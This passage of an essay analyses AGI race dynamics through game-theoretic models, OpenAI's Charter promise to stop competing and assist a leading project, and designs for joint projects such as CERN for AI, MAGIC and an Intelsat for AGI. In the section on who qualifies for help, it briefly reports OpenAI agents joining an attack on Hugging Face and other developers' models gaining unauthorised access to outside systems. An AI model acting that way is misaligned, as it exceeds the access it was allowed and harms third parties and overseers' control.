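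This creates a problem for anyone designing a cooperative arrangement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, but most of these also reveal what each team can do. They also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Tests that showed whether a rival was being careful, without showing how capable its system was, would avoid some of the difficulty.

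The percentages are not forecasts. They depend on invented scales for capability and safety, and on the assumption that a team can make its AI perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough, which nobody currently knows how to do. The direction in which each change moves the risk is more useful, but even that can reverse, as it does for the number of teams.

### Two countries racing for AGI

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the four-payoff approach to two countries, with the United States and China in mind. In their model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to speed up by spending less on reducing risk, and exactly one of them builds it.

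The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of catastrophe.

Speeding up alone therefore brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other and both are better off going slowly. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, the gain is 2, so a cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 produces a coordination game.

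With these payoffs, the earlier condition means that a country in the coordination game should go slowly if its p is greater than the gain divided by c. If the gain is 2, p must be above two thirds when c is 3, but only above one fifth when c is 10. The countries need less trust when haste is more dangerous, but they always need some, because c is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country that is sure its rival will speed up can't prevent the danger by going slowly, and would only lower its own chance of being first.

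Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. In the simplest form, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it. Suppose the gain from speeding up is 2 and c is 1. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is stable as long as mutual caution earns a country about 0.01 more per round than speeding up alone would. The required difference rises to 1 at a 50% chance and 9 at a 90% chance.

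In practice, a country that speeds up alone may well earn more in the meantime, since customers pay for better models. Cooperation would then need a threat, such as both countries speeding up permanently if either breaches the agreement. If AGI is still far off, this threat is enough as long as each country earns more per round when both are cautious than when both rush. This is a reason to make an agreement early. But the threat works only if each country can detect a breach, which is why Abraham and her co-authors think verification methods are essential.

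They also assume that both governments agree on the dangers and rewards. If one government thinks c is large and the other thinks it is tiny, the second will speed up whatever the first does, and the first will have no reason to hold back. Scientific work that led both governments to the same estimate of c could therefore do more for cooperation than a promise from either.

### Many developers and imperfect inspections

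*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) tries to show that cooperation could last among many developers, including companies and states. In each round of the model, a developer decides whether to cooperate, how much of its computing power to spend on AGI, and whether to share what it learns. Shared knowledge benefits everyone, and each developer that shares makes sharing more valuable for the rest. An audit has an 80% chance of catching a developer that is defecting, and new developers sometimes join the race.

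Young concludes that everyone can keep cooperating if shared knowledge grows fast enough, audits are cheap enough and punishments are severe enough. These conditions are plausible, but the proof is only a sketch and has gaps. It relies on a theorem about games in which everybody sees every breach, but Young's audits miss a fifth of the breaches they are meant to detect. As printed, the formula also gives a developer under punishment a higher payoff than one that defects unpunished, perhaps because Young entered a loss as a gain. With no data or simulations to support it, the result is best read as an illustration.

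Under the proposal, developers would form a consortium whose core members had, for example, at least 20% of the computing power of the leading laboratories and 80% of the best performance on standard tests. They would register training runs in advance and share their models' weights. A member that broke the rules would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours of confirmation, which would be a real punishment as long as the shared models were better than any the member could build alone. Young concedes that a developer could hide a small model from inspectors and scale it up later, and that rival blocs might form instead of one consortium.

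*Racing to the Precipice* suggests another difficulty. Members that shared everything would be almost equal in capability, and in the paper's model, a leading team with no advantage over its rivals takes no precautions if any enmity remains. Sharing would also make it easier for members to beat one another, so the consortium would need to reduce the rewards of doing so at the same time.

### What people do when they play

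These models assume that developers calculate well and pursue their goals consistently. Role-play shows how people behave when the choices are messier. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 sessions of the role-play game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policies, which can be almost anything, and decides what AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everybody loses. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included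 people working in or training for AI development or governance.

International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Races made the simulated world less stable, cyberattacks and cybersecurity often mattered, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. In most sessions, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for, and governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. The doubts about agreements are probably the most relevant finding for someone arranging cooperation, since they suggest that getting rivals to sign is not enough.

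There are good reasons not to treat these patterns as predictions. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already worried about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a result of the rules. Role-play is useful for revealing options and obstacles that a small model leaves out, such as a secret project or a government that nationalises a company, but it can't show how often any of them would occur.

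A controlled experiment captures less detail but lets researchers change one thing at a time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 45% risk.

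The main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum of 90% were no more careful than players facing 60%, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The clearest was that, other things equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

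The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer play in one version of the analysis (p-value 0.048) but not clearly in another (p-value 0.113). Because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Another important difference from the real race is that a player's haste endangered only that player. Still, if developers copy one another as these players did, visible restraint in the first few rounds could help more than a harsher penalty.

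### If the race is a different game

All of this advice could be wrong if developers are not in the game the analyst assumes, because small changes in the payoffs produce games that need very different remedies.

| Game | R, S, T, P | When caution pays | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 1, 5, 2 | Never, in a single round | Changing the payoffs, or making future rounds matter more |
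| Coordination game | 4, 1, 3, 2 | When p is above 1/2 | Inspections and other grounds for trust |
| Chicken | 4, 1, 5, 0 | When p is below 1/2 | Penalties for haste, or a settled rule about who gives way |
| No dilemma | 4, 3, 3, 2 | Always | Showing developers what their payoffs really are |

Chicken is the most troublesome case. Each developer would rather give way than have both hurry, but would like the other to give way first. Trust then makes things worse, because a developer that is confident its rival will be careful has more reason to hurry. Each side also gains by appearing reckless. The table shows that making mutual haste more frightening, which changes only P, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken.

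Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their main model assumes there is no added danger when a second country also speeds up, and they admit there might be. With their payoffs set as before, the game becomes chicken if the cost is 1 when one country speeds up and 4 when both do.

Developers might also have less reason to race than they think. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, T is lower than it looks and there may be no dilemma. Their analysis deliberately covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. A company with a very long lead also has less reason to cut corners, so the game an industry is in could change over time.

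Two rivals can even be playing different games. A developer that fears AGI might prefer mutual caution to winning, while its rival prefers to win. Caution is also a matter of degree, since companies can test a little more or a little less, and they may break an agreement by accident. A mediator could begin by asking each developer to rank the four outcomes and guess how its rival would rank them. The answers won't always be honest, since a developer in a game of chicken has an incentive to claim that it will never slow down. The mediator should compare them with what the developer did the last time caution meant giving something up.

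## Stepping aside to help the leader

Two developers in a game of chicken can avoid the worst outcome by settling in advance which of them will give way. OpenAI set itself such a rule in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research organisation. This remains the only well-known promise by a frontier developer to help a rival reach AGI first.

### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried about a race late in AGI development. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

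The promise follows from OpenAI's stated mission, which is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. The company would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else bring this about. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by a coalition critical of the company's restructuring.

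In the same Charter, however, OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge, because it thinks policy work and safety advocacy alone would achieve too little. It can keep both commitments only if it knows when to switch from one to the other. The Charter is vaguest on this point. It doesn't say who decides, doesn't define "success", and gives the two-year trigger only as an example.

### What binds OpenAI now

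Before 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm operated under an agreement that put the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. Investors would therefore have had little basis for objecting if OpenAI had stepped aside.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for a list of commitments. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees that the new company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only explicit duty in this passage is to publish the Charter, while the clause about using its principles describes what the company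 will do, although OpenAI signed it.

Delaware's account is stronger. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), says the commitments include the company "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. A court, though, would look at the underlying statement. Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's compliance describes the duty as adopting the Charter's principles in one place and publishing them in another.

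OpenAI must keep the Charter public, and it has told two attorneys general that it will work by the Charter's principles. But the California memorandum doesn't mention ceasing to compete with a leading project or assisting it, say what would trigger this, or give anyone the power to order OpenAI to step aside.

The memorandum also does little to stop OpenAI from rewriting the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, a reduction in its own voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Changes to the Charter aren't on that list. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address that OpenAI controls, so it's unclear whether it means the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. The memorandum itself is harder to undo, since it ends only if both parties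 consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the two parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help probably couldn't sue for it.

Another paragraph, which may matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The stop-and-assist promise appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", which is a good argument for treating a decision to step aside as a safety issue. OpenAI could reply that stepping aside is a business decision. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

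In April 2026, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contains no promise to step aside for anyone. The closest passage says OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That sounds more like a shared slowdown than help for a leader, and it is a prediction, not a commitment. A news report reposted by index.vn (2026) called the change a 180-degree shift. By June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) described the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

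Leaving the promise out of a new document doesn't cancel it, but OpenAI has given little reason to rely on it. Altman doesn't mention the Charter or withdraw anything in it, and he promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, but little indication of how the company regards it. The coalition asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report whether it still stands by the promise and what it has done to prepare. Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with helping one developer get further ahead of the others.

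### Whether the trigger has already been met

If OpenAI's expectations are right, a rival may already have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI, at least internally, before 2027. The leading American developers are only weeks apart, so if Altman is right, Anthropic or Google very likely has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2028.

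OpenAI can resist this conclusion in several ways. Its promise applies only if the rival comes close "before we do", and OpenAI can claim to be ahead because it has unreleased models. It can say that no rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious enough, since it has never named one that is. Or it can take a stricter view of what counts as AGI than its chief executive does, and point out that the best models fail at Epoch AI's office tasks. Each of these answers rests on OpenAI's judgement of itself or its competitors, so outsiders who suspect the company of breaking its promise can't show that it has.

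### Turning the promise into an agreement

A developer that wants others to believe it would step aside should begin by naming the projects it would help, or at least the tests they must pass. Outsiders should be able to check whether a project passes. For example, a project might have to admit independent assessors, follow a published safety framework, protect its model weights from theft and answer to someone who can remove its leaders.

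A developer should not need a spotless record to receive help, because hardly any would qualify. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It makes more sense to ask how quickly a developer noticed such an incident, what it disclosed and what it changed.

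Someone also has to judge when the trigger has been met. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how awkward this is. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows, from 2019 onwards, a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. An agreement from 2023 reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but a system might be dangerous years before it earned that much. In October 2025 the companies brought in an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made.

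It was reasonable for the panel in that contract to wait for a declaration, because OpenAI had something to gain by declaring AGI too early. A company that has promised to step aside is instead tempted to say nothing, so its panel needs the power to raise the question itself, perhaps every three months.

The panel would also need access to both companies' internal work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Forecasting AGI would be new work for them, but assessors with similar access to the helper and the leader could compare the two without either company showing its models to the other.

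The agreement then has to specify what the helper hands over. Some kinds of help are much harder to take back than others.

| Help | What the leader gains | Can the helper take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and test results | Better safeguards, with a smaller boost to capability | No, but sharing them is seldom dangerous |
| Staff on loan | Experienced people, who may work on safety or capability | Yes, though the leader keeps what it learned from them |
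| Computing power on lease | Faster work of every kind | Yes, when the lease ends |
| Model weights | A second system to study and test against | No, because the leader can copy them |

Restricting the help to safety work is hard. Suppose the leader uses 10 units of computing power for safety and the helper lends it 5 more. The leader could cut its own contribution to 5 and move the other 5 to capability research, leaving the safety total at 10. The agreement should require that total to rise to 15. The helper should share its model weights last, if at all, since a leader rarely needs a weaker model badly enough to justify the risk of a leak. If the helper hands over everything, including control, the two projects have in effect merged.

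In return, the helper needs access to the leader's safety results, a place for its own observers and some compensation, such as a share of the leader's profits. It also needs to be able to withdraw, perhaps if the leader failed an agreed safety test, shut out the assessors or came under new owners, or if the two years passed without AGI.

The right to withdraw is of little use if the helper has dismissed its researchers and let its models become outdated. Because leads are measured in weeks, a company that had been out of the race for a year would struggle to get back in. The helper could keep a small research team so that it could return, but the leader might then suspect that it was still competing. Letting the assessors inspect that team is probably the best compromise.

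### A worked example with three estimates

Suppose a trailing developer has promised to stop competing with the leader and help it if the leader has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The trailing developer puts the chance at 55%, the leader says 40%, and an outside panel says 50%. Whether the trailing developer must stop competing depends on how the agreement words this condition.

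| Wording of the trigger | Deciding figure | Must the helper stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The helper believes the chance is better than even | 55% | Yes |
| The leader reports that the chance is better than even | 40% | No |
| The panel finds that the chance is better than even | 50% | No |
| The panel finds that the chance is at least even | 50% | Yes |
| The average of the three estimates is at least even | 48.3% | No |
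| Any of the three puts the chance above even | 55% | Yes |

The Charter's wording is closest to the top row, since OpenAI names no other judge. But if OpenAI put the leader's chance of success at 55%, that would only give it a reason to start negotiating one of its case-by-case agreements, and the Charter sets no deadline for the talks. A leader that claimed its chance was 40% might not want an agreement, perhaps because it didn't want a rival's staff in its offices.

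The length of the window matters as much as the choice of judge. If the chance of success is the same every year, the panel's 50% over two years becomes 65% over three years and 29% over one. With a three-year window, even the leader's estimate would rise to 54%, and the helper would have to stop.

"Success" is also ambiguous. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone will build AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first, so each has a 30% chance. If success means winning the race, no company reaches the trigger, although AGI is almost certainly near. If it means building AGI at all, all three might reach it, and if they had all made the same promise, each would have to stop and help the others. A better rule would have the panel decide first whether AGI is near, whoever builds it, and then which qualifying project is ahead.

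No forecaster can reliably distinguish 50% from 51%, so it would be unwise for the agreement to depend on a single threshold. It could require the companies to admit assessors and settle terms once the panel's estimate passed 30%. The helper would have to stop only after two successive estimates of at least 50%. In the example, all three estimates are above 30%, so the preparations would begin no matter whose estimate was right.

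### How stepping aside could fail

Every developer may believe that it is the safest, since its leaders chose to found or join it and know their own precautions better than anyone else's. The project that OpenAI promised in its Charter to assist has to be safety-conscious but doesn't have to be safer than OpenAI, so a company can keep such a promise without admitting that its rival is better. It should still let outsiders decide who qualifies, and arrange this before it knows which rival will benefit.

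Investors are a more practical obstacle. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that they have grown more worried about OpenAI's finances as its revenue has fallen behind internal targets, and stepping aside would not cancel the company's contracts for computing power. The people who would have to approve stepping aside also have divided duties. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is one of the two exceptions.

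The other is Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. He has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. That is some evidence that directors can put safety ahead of revenue, but delaying a product is a small sacrifice compared with giving up the race. The best way to answer investors is to tell them early. If OpenAI described the promise and its trigger in the prospectus for its planned share listing, and classed stepping aside as a safety decision, investors would know about the promise before buying shares. OpenAI could also lease its unused computing power to the leader, which would cover part of the cost of stepping aside.

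Help could also increase the danger by speeding up the leader. Extra staff and computing power bring AGI closer and lengthen the leader's lead, which in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model makes it easier for one AI to defeat the rest. The helper can reduce this risk by giving only safety help and requiring the leader to spend the time it gains on testing. But the leader gains much less time if only one rival steps aside. If OpenAI stopped to help Anthropic, Google would still be only weeks behind, and Anthropic would have nearly as much reason to hurry as before. Each close rival could therefore promise to stop if the others do too. Even then, Chinese developers would be about half a year behind, so the leader would have only months to use.

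Finally, a company may drop the promise when keeping it becomes a burden. The Microsoft clause lasted for years while AGI seemed distant. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles, the two companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. The companies could end it because nobody else was a party to it.

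A stop-and-assist promise needs oversight from a party that gains nothing if it lapses. California's attorney general could provide this if OpenAI agreed to extend its existing 21-day notice requirement to changes to the Charter. OpenAI still wouldn't be forced to help anyone, but it would have to tell the attorney general before abandoning the promise. If OpenAI refused even this, its rivals should plan as though the promise no longer held.

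## Merging into a joint project

A developer that steps aside has to rely on the leader's promises from then on, whereas in a joint project it would keep a say in decisions. No frontier developers have formed such a project, but detailed proposals exist, and two of them copy organisations that governments ran for decades.

### Who would own it, vote and use the models

Companies could merge, with the owners of each receiving shares in the new company. This would need no treaty, though competition authorities would have to allow it. A government could instead take charge of its country's developers in a national project, as the United States did for the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

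The other designs are international. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that several governments fund and direct together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. An "Intelsat for AGI" would give countries shares and weighted votes, copying the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers a company in which people and governments around the world could buy shares.

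| Design | Owners | Who votes | Who may use the models | Is outside work banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial merger | The merged companies' shareholders | Shareholders, who elect a board | Paying customers | No |
| National project | One government, or companies under its direction | That government | The government, then anyone it permits | Possibly, within the country |
| CERN for AI | Member states | Member states, partly by investment | Anyone, for the safer models; fewer people for the riskier ones | No |
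| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Members, after safety checks | Yes, above a limit on computing power |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and private investors | Member states, by shareholding | Members and countries that keep the rules | Yes, above a limit, without approval |
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Shareholders, some with extra votes | Paying customers, within the host government's rules | Only if governments choose |

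Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, but high if private companies carry on as now. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and moderate under private companies. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has planned a CERN for AI in some detail. *Building CERN for AI* gives each member state one political representative on the board and requires a weighted supermajority for major decisions. Companies can advise but not vote. The first members would be European countries and others that CFG lists as trusted partners, such as Canada. CFG has suggested a budget of €35 billion over three years. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are far larger, though not necessarily over the same period, so the laboratory would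 be unlikely to lead the field. It would also leave other developers free to continue, so it would add a competitor to the race without merging any of the existing ones.

MAGIC's members would ban competing projects by prohibiting any training run outside MAGIC above a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Cloud-computing companies already track large jobs, so governments could order them to refuse any above the limit. Members would later keep a register of advanced AI chips and stop selling them to countries that had not joined. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. *Taking control* (2023), a later policy plan, also makes MAGIC responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

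Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would accept such a ban. They admit that a limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. They would lower the limit over time, but it would then apply to more and more ordinary work and become harder to enforce.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a full design for an Intelsat for AGI. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but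 companies wouldn't get votes.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would need its approval to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Countries outside the project could buy access to some of its models if they kept to the same limit, and would lose all AI-related trade if they didn't. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* notes that its author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the paper. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

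### What CERN and Intelsat show

CERN dates from 1954, and 23 countries now fund it, according to the think tank Chatham House. Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body, and a treaty secures its funding for longer than most politicians stay in office, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. CERN is good evidence that governments can share an expensive laboratory for decades. But particle physics rarely produces anything a member could quickly turn into money or weapons, so CERN has had little reason to hide its results. Its founders also didn't have to persuade profitable companies to stop competing with it.

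Intelsat is a closer match, because satellites were commercially valuable and important to foreign policy. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, the United States committed by law to a global satellite system in August 1962. It signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia two years later. The first satellite launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

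The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

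The United States' large lead helped Intelsat form. COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. European governments considered building a rival system, realised they couldn't, and negotiated the best terms they could get. Intelsat is therefore evidence that a country with a large lead may choose to share control. We can infer little from it about whether companies only weeks apart would merge, since each could still hope to win alone.

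The United States also accepted less power later in return for more at the start. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, it could have no more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT began to hand over management. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the leader in AGI might instead grow stronger, and so have less reason to promise to give up power later. Military use also differs, because armed forces built their own satellite systems, whereas the same AGI could plan deliveries for a company or an invasion for an army.

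### A company open to the world's investors

Bostrom's plan is closer to present arrangements than the public designs. His imaginary company, AGI Corp, would have several classes of stock, with perhaps 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to founders and citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. No country could own more than, say, 20% of the company.

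The host government would regulate AGI Corp and could stop it from training or releasing a model, but would promise not to seize the company. To make that promise more credible, AGI Corp could place data centres in several countries. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that its American data centres would shut down if enough of those governments objected.

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. A company could become the only one by buying its competitors, or the government could refuse to license any others. If there were several, his plan would spread ownership without merging the companies.

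Bostrom compares the plan with three public models. One of these, an American Manhattan Project for AGI, would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Bostrom puts it at about 0.96 for the national project, even if every American had an equal stake, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. He also thinks foreign governments would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned.

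A CERN for AGI could be fairer and more acceptable to rival powers. But Bostrom expects it to need a lot of public money, take a long time to set up, and be hard to protect from spies among its multinational staff. He finds an Intelsat for AGI more businesslike, though it would still need a treaty. Private investors could fund AGI Corp and would resist any attempt to seize it. However, governments might see an official project as more legitimate, and taxes on an American company's profits would go mainly to the United States.

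Bostrom's Gini figures measure who owns the company, but not who controls it. If 1 share in every 100 carried 1,000 votes and the other 99 carried one vote each, the holders of that 1% would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom gives these vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer voting power to be widely spread, but founders who now control their companies may not want to give up that control. His plan is the easiest to start, particularly now that the leading private developers are turning to the stock market, but it would spread wealth more reliably than power.

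### Whether the West should have only one project

Several of these designs could leave the West with a single project. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought tentatively think that would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. One reply is that a single project is inevitable, so people should start designing a good one now.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that starting a joint project early would help if one were inevitable, but they doubt that it is. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants more control can get it through contracts with several companies, as governments do in defence. Regulators could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell its rivals any model trained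 with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

They say their case would be weaker if it were impossible to protect more than one project from theft, if regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or if China were unable to speed up in response to a merger. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% has more reason to want a long pause for safety work, and could accept a greater concentration of power to get one.

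One suggested compromise is to centralise only part of the work. The joint project would do the initial, most general stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train larger models while keeping some competition for customers. The project would still have the best model to itself, so it would need strong outside oversight.

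### What pooling computing power buys

Suppose three developers have 40, 35 and 25 units of computing power. Together they have 100, or 2.5 times as much as the largest has alone. If the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, the time the largest developer would need to reach 100 units by itself is

12 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 6.8 months

Merging therefore gives the largest developer about seven months of growth at once. The members could use this to go faster, be more careful, or do some of each. The table assumes that the largest developer would otherwise have used all 40 of its units to build more capable models.

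| Units for capability | Units for safety | Months gained on the largest developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |

The project could also use all 100 units to train one large model, then test it for almost seven months before training a larger one, and still be no slower than the largest developer would have been alone. The choice between these options depends on who can start and stop training runs. Neither decision is on Forethought's draft list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could make both with its 52% of the votes unless the project's safety policy covered them.

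The actual gain would probably be smaller. If the merger stopped work for four months while the members combined their staff and data centres, less than three months of the gain would remain. Rivals could also cancel the gain by merging. Three foreign developers with 16, 14 and 10 units would have 40 between them, which is again 2.5 times the largest share. The gap between the two sides would then be the same as before.

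### The order of work

The first decision is who joins, because everything else depends on it. A small group can agree quickly, as Intelsat's founders did, but those left out may form a rival group. If the developers with 35 and 25 units merged without the largest, they would have 60 units against its 40, and the largest would have more reason to hurry. Forethought would start with a few founding countries and invite others later, including China. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance in making chips, so that China is more likely to join.

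The members then have to decide whether to transfer their computing power, staff and models to the project or lend them. Lending is easier to reverse, but it makes a long training run risky, since a member could withdraw partway through. The members also need a way to value different contributions. A developer with few chips but an excellent model will want credit for the model, and the others can't judge its value without inspecting it.

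A developer's influence over a joint project can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose the three developers' votes match their computing power, at 40%, 35% and 25%. Under simple majority rule, any two can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much influence as the largest. If decisions need two thirds, the two largest must both agree, and their combined 75% is enough, so the smallest has no influence. A unanimity rule would protect the smallest, but would also let any member block any decision.

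Forethought's design could let the United States make every major decision alone. According to the design's summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out the second condition. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed.

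For security, the members must choose between one site and several. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a single isolated facility, perhaps in Singapore, where scientists work in separate groups and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They concede that this might slow research and suggest an alternative network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to guard. CFG would keep the most sensitive work in-house and let outside institutions do the rest, so someone would have to judge in advance which results will be dangerous.

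A joint project also needs someone with the authority to stop unsafe work. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC match existing models with designs it could prove safe before building anything more capable. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove a model safe in this way, so the project might stop for a very long time, and governments would have to keep the worldwide ban in place meanwhile. CFG proposes an independent board that would audit the project and publish some of its findings, but a board that only advises can't halt a training run. A reasonable middle course would let a safety board suspend a run for 30 days and require a supermajority to overrule it. Some suspensions would be false alarms, and the members would have to accept the delay.

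Release rules determine who benefits from the project's models and who might misuse them. CFG would publish its less dangerous models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them. Wide release helps small companies and outside researchers, but nobody can recall a published model. Narrow release is safer but leaves more power with the project.

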